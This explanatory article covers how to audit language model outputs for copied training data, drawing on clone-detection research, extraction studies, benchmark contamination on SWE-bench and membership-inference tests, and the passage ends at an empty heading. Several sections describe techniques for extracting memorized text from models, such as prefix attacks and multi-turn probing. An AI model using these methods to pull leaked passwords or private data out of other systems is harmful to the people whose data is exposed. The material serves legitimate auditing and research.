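# Auditing AI model outputs for copied training data with clone detection

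## What an audit for copied training data measures

A language model is a program trained on a very large collection of text or source code to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting one small piece at a time. Much of its output is new, but some of it repeats passages of the training data, exactly or with small changes. An audit for copied training data looks for those passages in the output and measures how common they are. A copied passage may be code under a licence the user has never seen, or a password that somebody left in a public file.

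Software engineers had a similar problem with copied code long before language models. When programmers copy and paste code that contains a bug, they copy the bug too. *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research* (Roy and Cordy, 2007) reports estimates that about 5 to 20 percent of a software system can be duplicated code. Clone detectors are programs that look for these duplicates. A code clone is a pair of code fragments that are similar under a stated definition, whatever the reason for the similarity. Two programmers who have never met can therefore produce a clone, and so can a programmer and a language model.

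### Four types of clone

Roy and Cordy sort clones into four types. A five-line Python function is enough to show all of them. It takes a list of numbers and returns the average of the positive ones, or zero if there are none:

```python
def mean_positive(values):
    kept = [v for v in values if v > 0]
    if not kept:
        return 0
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

A Type 1 clone, or exact clone, differs from the original only in whitespace, layout and comments:

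```python
def mean_positive(values):
    # leave out refunds and empty entries
    kept = [v for v in values if v > 0]

    if not kept:
        return 0
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)    # plain average
```

A Type 2 clone, or renamed clone, keeps the syntax but may change the identifiers (the names a programmer chooses), the literals (values written directly into the code) or the types:

```python
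def average_gain(trades):
    wins = [t for t in trades if t > 100]
    if not wins:
        return 0
    return sum(wins) / len(wins)
```

The 0 in the second line has become 100, so this function gives different answers from the original. It is still a Type 2 clone, because the definition concerns syntax, not behaviour. Svajlenko and Roy (2020) note in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* that fragments with the same structure can even have no behaviour in common.

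In a Type 3 clone, or edited clone, whole statements differ. Here one statement is new, the last one has changed, and the names have changed as well, which the definition allows:

```python
def average_gain(trades):
    wins = [t for t in trades if t > 0]
    print(len(wins), "winning trades")
    if not wins:
        return 0
    return round(sum(wins) / len(wins), 2)
```

A Type 4 clone, or semantic clone, does the same thing with different syntax:

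```python
def mean_positive(values):
    total = count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > 0:
            total += v
            count += 1
    return total / count if count else 0
```

Rounding aside, this version returns the same answer as the original for every list of numbers, although hardly a line survives.

Svajlenko and Roy call Types 1 and 2 well defined but Types 3 and 4 "fuzzy", because researchers disagree on how many edits a Type 3 clone can contain and how closely a Type 4 clone's behaviour has to match. Expert judgement does not settle the question, since three experts in an experiment described by Roy and Cordy disagreed about more than 60 percent of the clones that a tool had found. Anyone who reports a count of Type 3 clones therefore also has to report the threshold they used.

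Researchers have since applied the scale to language models, though sometimes only in part. Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in our Stars*, searched for clones of Types 1 to 3 between generated code and the official solutions of a programming benchmark, and found signs that two models may have trained on the solutions. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, searched only for Types 1 and 2 because they wanted to identify the source of each piece of code. They argue that a Type 3 or Type 4 match may be a reworking of one source or a generalisation over many, so no single source can be treated as the correct one.

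### The same scale for prose

Copying in prose has a similar range, from verbatim copies through light edits and paraphrases to reused ideas. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) reprints a well-known example of a light edit from the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's GPT-4 produced several paragraphs of a Times article about taxi drivers, but with "yellow cabs" where the newspaper had "signature yellow cabs", and without a paragraph on the city's income from taxi licences.

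In *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2022), Lee, Le and colleagues looked for verbatim copies, paraphrases and reused ideas in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They counted text as a paraphrase if it swapped in synonyms or reordered words, and as a reused idea if it condensed or expanded the core content. Their detector misses more copies as the wording moves further from the original. On one labelled test set, it found 99 percent of the verbatim copies, 72 percent of the paraphrases and 41 percent of the reused ideas.

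A verbatim copy corresponds roughly to a Type 1 clone, and a light edit to Type 2 or 3. The analogy fails for Type 4, because text cannot be run. An auditor can run the loop version of `mean_positive` and the original on the same lists and compare the answers. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, test generated code this way for a kind of copying they call functional memorization. No such test can settle whether two paragraphs express the same idea, so a reader has to judge. The analogy is also imperfect for renaming, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does, while replacing the nouns in a sentence usually changes what it says.

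### Memorization and extraction

Clone types describe the relationship between two pieces of text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs.

The definitions rest on probability. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability that it continues a prompt p with the tokens y₁ to yₙ is the product of the steps:

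P(y₁ … yₙ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

According to *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a model has memorized a training sequence when it gives that sequence an unusually high probability, which indicates that its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) hold information about the sequence. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorized sequence by prompting it.

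Length matters so much because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a given 10-token continuation appears about 35 percent of the time and a 50-token one about 0.5 percent of the time. To produce a specific long passage reliably, a model must assign a probability near 1 to almost every token, which seldom happens through ordinary fluency alone. The usual minimum for a claim of extraction is 50 tokens, or roughly 37 English words. Cooper uses this minimum to criticize a study that counted matches of only five words towards the share of a book that a model had memorized.

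A model can also memorize far more text than anyone will extract from it. Cooper and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3 percent of the book is in passages they would expect to extract word for word within 100,000 attempts.

Reproduction is near-verbatim when it matches the source except for edits within a stated tolerance. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) measures closeness by BLEU, a score for shared runs of words, and by Levenshtein similarity, which depends on how many single-character edits separate two texts. Meeus and colleagues call generated code near-verbatim if its BLEU score is at least 0.75. Cooper and colleagues allow up to five token edits in a 50-token passage. Audits with different tolerances can report different amounts of copying for the same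 outputs.

### Four claims behind one match

Suppose a model writes `mean_positive` character for character, and a clone detector finds the same five lines in a public repository. It is tempting to draw four conclusions at once:

1. The output resembles a source.
2. The source was in the training data.
3. The model memorized it.
4. The reproduction is unlawful or harmful.

Clone detection directly measures only resemblance between pieces of code. Svajlenko and Roy describe a clone detector as a function with two inputs, a collection of source code and a set of settings. The calculation uses no information about the model or its training.

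If the reference corpus (the collection that outputs are compared with) is the training data itself, a match shows that the source was in the training data. A match on the open web does not show this, and neither does a model's ability to complete a passage. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 50-token sequences whose second half the models could supply word for word from the first. The researchers deleted those sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40 percent of them. Many of the completed sequences had near-duplicates that the deletion had missed, and others were easy patterns such as counting. When a stricter filter also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1 percent. Cooper and colleagues would count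 the near-duplicates as training data, since the model did see the content. That view seems the better one, and it makes the experiment mainly evidence that "in the training data" is hard to define, and only weak evidence that models reinvent long passages.

A match does not prove memorization, even when the source was certainly in the training data. Cooper gives a simple example: a prompt says "Repeat after me" and then quotes the first sentence of *Harry Potter*. The chatbot's answer matches the book perfectly, but it has only copied the prompt. `mean_positive` is a less obvious case, because anyone who knows Python might write it. A fair test is whether a model that never saw the source would have written the same thing. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) made this precise in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* by comparing models trained with and without a given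 document. Meeus and colleagues apply the idea to code, using a reference model that is as similar as possible to the audited one but has not seen the code in question.

Whether copied output infringes copyright depends on factors that a similarity score doesn't measure. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for infringement under United States law: the material is protected expression, someone has copied it in the legal sense, and no exception such as fair use applies. Copyright does not protect ideas or methods, and `mean_positive` is little more than a method. The paper concludes that memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. Cooper and Grimmelmann give memorization more legal weight. They argue that a model that has memorized a work is itself a "copy" of it under copyright law, but they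 too decline to say whether such a copy infringes.

Clone detectors can also miss harmful copying. A leaked password takes up one line, and the detectors usually ignore anything shorter than 6 to 15 lines.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor collects outputs, chooses a reference corpus, matches the outputs against it, applies a threshold, compares the result with a baseline, and reviews a sample by hand. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an early study of code models, uses most of these steps.

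The researchers had CodeParrot, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes Python, generate 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens each, prompted only with the start-of-text marker. They could compare these with the actual training data, about 5 million files, because CodeParrot's developers had published it. They matched outputs to files with Simian, a clone detector, and accepted only Type 1 clones, as the strongest evidence of copying. They kept Simian's default minimum of six lines to exclude trivial matches such as `a = 1`, though this would also exclude the five-line `mean_positive`. They found 40,125 distinct matching fragments, and about 57 percent of the outputs contained at least one.

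The hand review covered 381 fragments, enough for a margin of error of five percentage points at 95 percent confidence. Two of the researchers sorted the fragments by content, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. Licence and copyright notices appeared in 216 fragments, and import statements, the lines that load other code, appeared in 129.

Those two numbers show what a baseline would have added to the study by Yang and colleagues, which counted every match as memorization. Licence notices recur in many files, so a model trained on other public code would probably produce some of the same ones. The figure of 40,125 fragments is a sound count of long exact matches with the training data, but it is probably too high as a count of what CodeParrot learned from particular files.

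Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it reproduced the next ten exactly. It did so for 7.5 percent of the passages in its training data and about 1.8 percent of matched controls, which were comparable passages from entries too recent to be in that data. The baseline rate for unseen text was therefore roughly a quarter of the rate for training text. An auditor can use such controls to calibrate the threshold.

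### Counting the errors

Three ratios describe how well a test works. The table uses a hypothetical set of 10,000 generated functions, each paired with a possible source, of which 100 pairs are true clones. The error rates are those that Meeus and colleagues measured for a language model that judged whether two functions behave alike.

| | True clone | Not a clone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 68 | 99 | 167 |
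| Not flagged | 32 | 9,801 | 9,833 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate, called recall in clone detection, is the share of actual positives that the test flags, here 68 of the 100 true clones, or 68 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the test wrongly flags, here 99 of the 9,900 pairs that are not clones, or 1 percent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actual positives, here 68 of 167, or about 41 percent. Most of the flags are wrong, even with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, because pairs that are not clones outnumber the clones by 99 to 1. If half of the 10,000 pairs were clones, the same judge's precision would be about 99 percent.

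What counts as an error depends on the claim being tested. A clone detector makes a false positive when it flags two fragments that are not really similar, but in a test of memorization even a perfect match can be a false positive. Suppose the audited model writes `mean_positive` exactly as it appears in the repository. The clone detector is right to flag it, but if a model that never saw the repository writes the same five lines, the match is no evidence of memorization.

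## Choosing the outputs to test and the text to compare them with

Before any matching, an auditor chooses how to prompt the model and which text to compare its outputs with. These choices can change the measured rate of copying for the same model more than tenfold.

### Three ways to collect outputs

An auditor can give the model the opening of a training document and check whether it continues with the rest, which researchers call a prefix attack. Another option is to sample outputs with no specific prompt, as Yang and colleagues did with CodeParrot. The auditor can also send ordinary requests, such as a request for a tutorial on changing a tyre. The resulting percentages answer different questions and have different denominators:

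| Source of the outputs | Question | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Openings of training documents | Can the model reproduce this document? | Training passages tested |
| No specific prompt | What does the model generate by default? | Outputs sampled |
| Ordinary requests | How much copied text do users receive? | Responses, or characters of text, for a stated mix of requests |

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared prefix attacks, everyday-sentence prompts and unprompted sampling on three models whose training data is public. They collected 10,000 outputs per method for each model and corpus, and searched the whole corpus for matches. Under prefix attacks, 9.0 to 13.6 percent of the outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the training data. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, the share was 0.4 to 0.9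 percent. With no prompt, it ranged from 1.9 to 41.4 percent and was highest for OLMo 3 32B.

A model can copy more without a prompt than under a prefix attack. The attack starts from randomly chosen documents, most of which the model cannot continue word for word, while an unprompted model probably tends to produce the kinds of text that recur most in its training data. Of 100 matched OLMo 3 outputs that the researchers inspected, 72 were coding exercises or other code. Repetition does not fully explain the difference, however. When the researchers counted only passages that occur once in the corpus, a smaller model called Comma still copied slightly more without a prompt (6.6 percent of outputs) than under attack (5.1 percent).

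Even a single set of outputs can give several copying rates, so reports of 2 percent and 30 percent could describe the same experiment. In the prefix attacks, only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of outputs contained the document's true next 50 tokens, so most of the long matches came from other documents. The researchers sampled ten outputs per opening, and 21.1 to 35.9 percent of openings led to a long match at least once.

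All three were base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Barmina and colleagues warn that this training could raise or lower the rates. Their everyday sentences are also not real requests, so their results are a poor guide to what chatbot users receive.

### Copying in response to ordinary requests

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) sent 3,696 prompts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google chatbots from 2024. The prompts covered 15 writing tasks, including short stories, film reviews, essays, encyclopedia entries and tutorials. The developers had not disclosed their training data, so the researchers used 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022 as the reference corpus. They counted a character as reproduced if it belonged to a string of at least 50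 characters that appears exactly in that corpus, but did not count text the model had copied from the prompt.

By this measure, the share of text that overlapped with the web ranged from about 7 percent for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to 15 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The often-quoted "up to 15 percent" is the average share of text for the model with the most overlap, not the share of responses that contain copying. This average also depends on the mix of tasks. Encyclopedia entries averaged over 27 percent overlap, while half of the stories written for prompts from a Reddit forum had none.

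The researchers ran the same search on human writing for three of the tasks. The median human text had no overlap in any of them, while the models' medians reached 7.5 percent. But human film reviews had an average overlap above 7 percent. The researchers checked the 135 human reviews with at least 80 percent overlap and found that people had copied 122 of them from older reviews.

Fifty characters is a low threshold, however. It is less than a third of the usual 50-token minimum for extraction, and it lets in stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Only about 2.5 percent of the responses contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000. Comparing news articles gives better evidence of memorization. When the models wrote about events from before their training cutoff, the overlap was almost twice as high as for later events.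 Six of nine models also had code in their longest match, although the prompts did not specifically ask for any.

Chatbots usually run with a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the developer places before the conversation, which can also affect how much they copy. When Aerni and colleagues used one that discouraged copying, the overlap for the Llama 3.1 models fell from around 16 percent to around 6 percent. An audit of ordinary use should therefore run the model with the system prompt that its users get.

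### What each reference corpus misses

The best reference corpus is the training data, but few developers publish it, and searching it takes a lot of computation. Barmina and colleagues used 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours to build the search index for OLMo 3's roughly 6 trillion tokens. If a search of that index finds no match, the passage does not occur word for word in the data. A corpus this large also produces short matches by chance. None of their natural-sentence prompts occurs in full in the training data, but the prompts still shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, and one shared a run of 49.

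A web-scale substitute for the training data works for any model, but it can undercount or overcount copying. It misses copying from private data and from anything newer than the snapshot. It also contains pages that the developer may never have used, so some matches are not copies of training data. Missing sources lower the count, while stock phrases and unused pages raise it, so "rough estimate" seems a safer description of Aerni and colleagues' figures than their own term, "lower bound".

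An auditor who has only part of a model's training data can miss most of the copying. One of the models Barmina and colleagues studied, DFM Decoder, began as a copy of Comma, which had been trained on English text, and was then trained further on a mixture that was two-thirds Danish. Without a prompt, it writes mostly in Danish. Of its unprompted outputs, 11 percent contained a long match with the Danish corpus, but an auditor with only the English corpus would have found long matches in just 1.9 percent.

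A missing match proves little when the reference corpus lacks many of the possible sources. Suppose that 10 percent of a model's outputs contain a copied passage and that the corpus holds 60 percent of the sources. Even a perfect search then finds copying in only 6 percent of the outputs. Another 4 percent contain copies that the search cannot find, so an output without a match still has a 4.3 percent chance (4/94) of containing a copied passage. If the corpus holds only 10 percent of the sources, that chance is 9.1 percent, barely below the 10 percent chance before the search.

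The third option is a small set of protected items, such as one company's source code or the answers to a test. The count covers only those items, so the auditor can't infer from a low count how much the model copied from other sources. But the auditor knows exactly what to look for and can test every item many times.

### Benchmark answers as a small reference corpus

Researchers score models on sets of problems called benchmarks. If a benchmark's answers were in a model's training data, the model's score may partly reflect memorization, so those answers are a natural set of protected items.

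Siddiq and colleagues used the HumanEval benchmark, a set of 164 short Python exercises. With the clone detector NiCad, they found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had produced Type 1 clones of 4 official solutions, rising to 11 with Type 2 clones included and 32 with Type 3 as well. They then corrected the spelling, formatting and other faults in the exercises, so the model could not have seen the new wording before. The total rose from 32 to 42, though it should have fallen if GPT-3.5 had been recalling answers from the familiar wording.

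The researchers found no sign of HumanEval in the training data of StarCoder, an open model, yet the model produced clones of 8 HumanEval solutions. Short exercises have a limited number of natural answers, so Type 3 matches on them are weak evidence of copying.

The best-known case of contamination involves the longer problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from public Python projects, each with a human-written fix called the gold patch. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, of 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, 59.4 percent had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Second, every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the gold patch,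 or exact details of the problem statement, for some problems.

To find this out, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns per problem to get the other models to produce them. A second model then checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strongest cases.

The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest memorization. Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's ID and reproduced the fix, including the file path and line numbers, which is very hard to explain without memorization. GPT-5.2 received a hint that the program should not query the database when the username is missing. The gold patch is two lines that return early if the username or password is missing. A good programmer could guess most of that from the hint, though the hint did not mention the password. OpenAI does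 not give the share of the 500 problems that models could reproduce, so its evidence establishes contamination but not how common it is.

To control for such hints, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reveals each problem statement piece by piece, before the model has seen any of the project's files. It records whether the model recalls nothing useful, the affected files, the logic of the fix or the patch itself. The auditor still needs a baseline for how often models guess correctly. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), an earlier study found that models could name the right file for up to 76 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems, but also for up to 53 percent of problems from outside the benchmark.

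OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) later fixed or removed 480 of that benchmark's 731 tasks. It also stops models from looking up the answers during the test, but it cannot undo memorization during training.

*E2E-SWE* (2026), a newer benchmark, has models build whole programs from a specification and measures what share of the 12-token sequences in their code also appears in the original project. Three Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) exceeded 50 percent on 24 to 30 tasks each, while eight other models never did. All the models had the same specifications, so the tasks alone can hardly explain the overlap.

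*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports less overlap for two earlier models, whose successful solutions shared on average roughly a third to a half of their added lines with the reference. The paper cites this as evidence that the models did not copy the solutions verbatim. But an average can hide a few complete copies, so it is more useful to count the tasks whose overlap exceeds a threshold, as *E2E-SWE* does.

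### Testing for membership when the training data is secret

If the training data is secret, an auditor can still test whether a particular piece of code was in it, provided that the model's token probabilities are available. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. The simplest test averages the log-probability of the N tokens in a function x:

score(x) = (1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

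A score above a chosen threshold counts as a sign of membership. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares nine such methods on eight code models. Some of the methods use only the least likely tokens, or compare the score with that of a smaller model. One, ReCaLL, measures how the score changes when a few unseen functions precede the one under test. The test set, CodeSnitch, has 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. Half come from public training corpora and half from code published in 2024 or later, which the researchers assume the models never saw.

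The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random training function scores higher than a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the Python functions, ReCaLL averaged 0.796, and the other methods ranged from about 0.51 to 0.61. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, ReCaLL found 28 percent of the training functions and the simple average found 11 percent.

Li and colleagues then altered the training functions according to the clone types and left the unseen functions as they were. For the model StarCoder2 7B, the AUC changed as follows:

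| Change to the training functions | Average log-probability | ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 0.830 |
| Type 1: new formatting | 0.600 | 0.839 |
| Type 2: names replaced by synonyms | 0.548 | 0.811 |
| Type 3: 10 percent of lines changed | 0.517 | 0.766 |
| Type 3: 50 percent of lines changed | 0.483 | 0.730 |
| Types 2 and 3 combined | 0.466 | 0.699 |

Reformatting the code barely changes the AUC, but renaming and rewriting lower it. An AUC below 0.5 means that the altered training functions usually score as less likely to be training data than code the model has never seen. The decline is partly because the alterations make any code look unusual. When the researchers altered both halves of the test set in the same way, the combined change lowered ReCaLL's AUC only from 0.786 to 0.711.

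A more serious problem with the test set is that the unseen functions are also newer. When Li and colleagues replaced the unseen functions with code from 2026, the AUC of the simple average rose from 0.578 to 0.738, although the models and the training functions had not changed. The method was evidently detecting new code as well as unseen code. The simple average also worked best on the CodeLlama models, even though no public document confirms that they trained on these functions. They may have, but a test that detects the age of code would be expected to give the same result. On this evidence, a membership test can help identify functions to examine more closely, but it cannot establish that a particular function was in the training data.

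Cooper and colleagues point out that models memorize only part of their training data, so a text may have been in that data even if a prefix attack fails to extract it.

### Near-duplicates across datasets

Whether a project's code was in the training data is also not always a clear yes or no, because programmers copy code between projects. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 4.5 million projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which 70 percent of the code consisted of clones of older files. A developer can leave a project out of the training data and still include its code through somebody else's copy.

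The researchers measured this overlap between CodeSearchNet, a collection of about 6.4 million code snippets that several older models trained on, and five smaller datasets that other researchers use to train and test models for specific tasks. Two snippets counted as near-duplicates if the Jaccard similarity of their names and literals (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in either snippet) was at least 0.8 with repeats ignored and at least 0.7 with repeats counted. In three of the datasets, 22.8, 15.0 and 13.8 percent of the snippets had a near-duplicate in CodeSearchNet. In the other two, fewer than 5 percent did.

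Such overlaps can raise a model's test scores. Hernández López and colleagues trained models with and without the overlapping snippets and tested them on those snippets. The models trained on them scored higher on all four tasks, though with ordinary fine-tuning the difference was statistically significant on only two.

Overlap also defeats attempts to filter the data by licence. In *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code*, Popescu (2025) searched public training datasets totalling 514 million files for code under strong copyleft licences, which require modified versions to carry the same licence. He found 38 million exact duplicates, and at least 5 percent of every dataset overlapped with such code. The one dataset he examined more closely also contained near-duplicates.

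Cooper and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by making the tolerance part of the definition. A passage s counts as a member of the training data D at tolerance ε if D contains some passage y of the same length with d(y, s) ≤ ε, where d measures how much two passages differ. At a tolerance of zero, only an exact copy counts. If the training data contains `mean_positive` only under another name, the original is not a member at zero tolerance but may be one at a higher tolerance.

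Text that an auditor treats as unseen, including any matched controls, must also have no near-duplicate in the training data within the chosen tolerance. A recent date does not guarantee this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of their "unseen" functions from 2024 and later may have earlier copies that the models trained on.

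## Finding exact and renamed copies in a large corpus

After collecting a set of outputs and a reference corpus, an auditor looks for passages that the two share. A plain text search can miss a copy whose layout or names differ from the source, so clone detectors first normalize the code to remove such differences. The corpus may also contain trillions of tokens, and comparing every output with every file would take far too long, so large audits search an index instead.

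### Normalizing the code

The renamed clone `average_gain` differs from `mean_positive` in almost every line. These are the second lines of the two functions:

```python
kept = [v for v in values if v > 0]
wins = [t for t in trades if t > 100]
```

A detector for Type 1 clones removes the comments and layout and splits the remaining code into tokens. These tokens are units of the programming language, such as names, operators and brackets, not the word pieces that a language model processes. Each line above has 13 tokens. In Python, indentation shows which statements belong to a function or a loop, so a detector that deletes all the spaces loses that information.

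The two lines still differ in their names and numbers. To find Type 2 clones, the detector also replaces every name with one placeholder and every literal with another. With V for names and N for literals, both lines become:

```
V = [ V for V in V if V > N ]
```

Any method that finds exact copies will now find the renamed copy too.

Which names to replace with placeholders is a matter of judgement. If the detector replaces function names such as `sum` and `len`, then `sum(kept) / len(kept)` becomes `V(V) / V(V)`, which also matches `max(x) / min(x)`. Even if it keeps the names of built-in functions, using a single placeholder for all variables makes `total / count` identical to `count / total`. A stricter rule accepts a match only if consistently renaming the names in one fragment produces the other.

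Early versions of MOSS, a widely used plagiarism detector for student programs, had a rule of this kind. But Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003) report in *Winnowing* that a single placeholder worked just as well once they made the shortest allowed match one unit longer. They give no figures for this. MOSS also compares programs from one class, while a corpus of millions of files offers many more chances for an accidental match, so the stricter rule may be more useful there.

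Normalization can also remove text that an auditor is looking for, such as a leaked password (a literal) or a licence notice (usually a comment). An auditor who wants to find these as well as renamed code has to search the original text separately.

### How Winnowing picks fingerprints

MOSS uses winnowing to find shared passages without comparing full texts. Winnowing reduces each document to fingerprints, a small selection of hashes. A hash function turns a string into a number, always the same number for the same string.

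The method has two settings: k, the length of the strings it hashes, and w, the number of hashes it considers at a time. Take k = 5 and w = 4, and apply them to the end of `mean_positive`. With the variable names replaced and the spaces removed, it reads `sum(V)/len(V)`. These 13 characters contain nine overlapping strings of five characters, known as 5-grams or, in general, k-grams. The hashes below are invented for the example:

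| 5-gram | Hash |
|---|---|
| `sum(V` | 52 |
| `um(V)` | 17 |
| `m(V)/` | 83 |
| `(V)/l` | 40 |
| `V)/le` | 29 |
| `)/len` | 66 |
| `/len(` | 91 |
| `len(V` | 35 |
| `en(V)` | 74 |

A window of four hashes now slides down the list one step at a time. In each window, Winnowing keeps the smallest hash, or the rightmost of them if there is a tie:

| Window | Smallest hash |
|---|---|
| 52, 17, 83, 40 | 17 |
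| 17, 83, 40, 29 | 17 |
| 83, 40, 29, 66 | 29 |
| 40, 29, 66, 91 | 29 |
| 29, 66, 91, 35 | 29 |
| 66, 91, 35, 74 | 35 |

The fingerprints are 17, 29 and 35. Neighbouring windows often have the same minimum, which is why six windows produce only three fingerprints.

Suppose a second file consists only of `sum(V)/N`. It shares the seven characters `sum(V)/` with the first file, so it also shares the hashes 52, 17 and 83. Its fourth and last 5-gram, `(V)/N`, is new. If this 5-gram hashes to 60, the minimum in the file's only window is 17, and the two files share a fingerprint. If it hashes to 9, the minimum is 9, and Winnowing misses the match.

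This cannot happen with a shared run of eight characters. A run of t characters contains t − k + 1 k-grams, so if t is at least w + k − 1, the run contains at least w k-grams, enough to fill a window. That window appears in both documents with the same hashes in the same order. Winnowing chooses a fingerprint using only the hashes inside the window, so it selects the same one in both documents. With k = 5 and w = 4, the guarantee starts at 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 characters. Shared runs of five to seven characters may or may not produce a common fingerprint, and shorter runs never do unless two different strings have the same hash.

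Simpler ways of choosing hashes lack this guarantee. If a detector keeps every fourth hash, a single character added at the start of a file shifts all the positions, and the fingerprints no longer match. Keeping only the hashes divisible by some number survives insertions but can leave long stretches of text with no fingerprint. When Schleimer and colleagues kept the hashes divisible by 50 on 500,000 web pages, they found a gap of almost 30,000 characters.

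Winnowing has to store enough fingerprints to keep this guarantee. When the window moves one step, the old and new windows together cover w + 1 hashes. Winnowing selects a new fingerprint only if the smallest of these hashes just left the window or just entered it. If the hashes are random, this happens with probability 2/(w + 1), so winnowing keeps that share of the hashes. The share is 40 percent for w = 4 and about 2 percent for w = 100, and Schleimer and colleagues measured almost exactly the latter on their web pages. But with w = 100 and k = 50, as in that experiment, the guarantee covers only matches of at least 149 characters.

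MOSS stores the fingerprints in an inverted index, which lists the files and positions where each hash occurs. To check a program, it looks up the program's fingerprints and ranks the indexed files by how many they share with it. It can also discard matches with known boilerplate, such as code that the instructor gave to the whole class. An auditor could use the same feature to exclude standard licence texts from a count.

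Schleimer and colleagues write that users have never reported a false positive from MOSS, where a false positive means two different strings with the same hash. Two students who independently write the same line still produce a match. Only a large enough k protects against this, and the researchers chose theirs by looking at results, without a formal experiment.

### How JPlag scores a pair of programs

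Winnowing finds shared passages, but an auditor may also want to know how much of a program those passages make up. JPlag, another plagiarism detector for student programs, calculates this directly. Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen (2002) describe it in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*.

JPlag's tokens are coarser than those in the example above. It uses one token for the start of a method, another for an assignment and another for a call. By default, JPlag ignores names, literals and everything inside an expression, so `count++` and `count = count * 7` each become a single assignment token.

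To compare two programs, JPlag finds the longest run of tokens that occurs in both and marks it, so that no other match can use those tokens. It then looks for the longest run among the unmarked tokens, and continues until no remaining run reaches the minimum match length, which is nine tokens by default. The similarity of programs A and B is the share of their tokens that the marked runs cover:

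sim(A, B) = 2 × (tokens in the marked runs) / (length of A + length of B)

Suppose A has 40 tokens and B has 50, and they share runs of 20, 12 and 7 tokens. JPlag ignores the run of seven because it is shorter than the minimum match length, so the similarity is 2 × 32 / 90, or 71 percent. With a minimum of five, the similarity would be 87 percent. In tests by Prechelt and colleagues, lower minimums tended to add accidental matches, while higher ones missed more of the copying.

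When set to flag every pair of programs with a similarity of at least 50 percent, JPlag made no mistakes on three of four sets of student Java programs. The programs in the fourth set averaged only 43 lines, and the task left little choice in how to write them. JPlag found four of the six plagiarized pairs in that set and wrongly flagged seven others. Short benchmark exercises resemble the fourth set much more than the other three.

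Prechelt and colleagues also invited programmers to disguise copied programs. The participants changed names 44 times and comments 30 times. None of these changes had any effect, because JPlag discards names and comments before comparing programs.

JPlag's formula works well for comparing two students' versions of the same assignment, but it can badly understate copying by a language model. If a model copies a 40-token output in full from a file of 1,000 tokens, the similarity is 2 × 40 / 1,040, or less than 8 percent. Dividing the matched tokens by the length of the output alone gives 100 percent. An audit usually needs the second figure because it is meant to establish whether the output came from the file, rather than how similar the two are overall. The choice matters because people cite low JPlag scores as evidence against copying, as in the dispute over the Python library chardet.

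JPlag is also too slow for a large corpus, because it compares programs in pairs. Checking 20,000 outputs against 5 million files would take 100 billion comparisons. JPlag works well for a small set of protected files, or for a closer look at candidates from a faster search. Newer versions support Python and can exclude code that all the programs are expected to share.

### An early search with Simian

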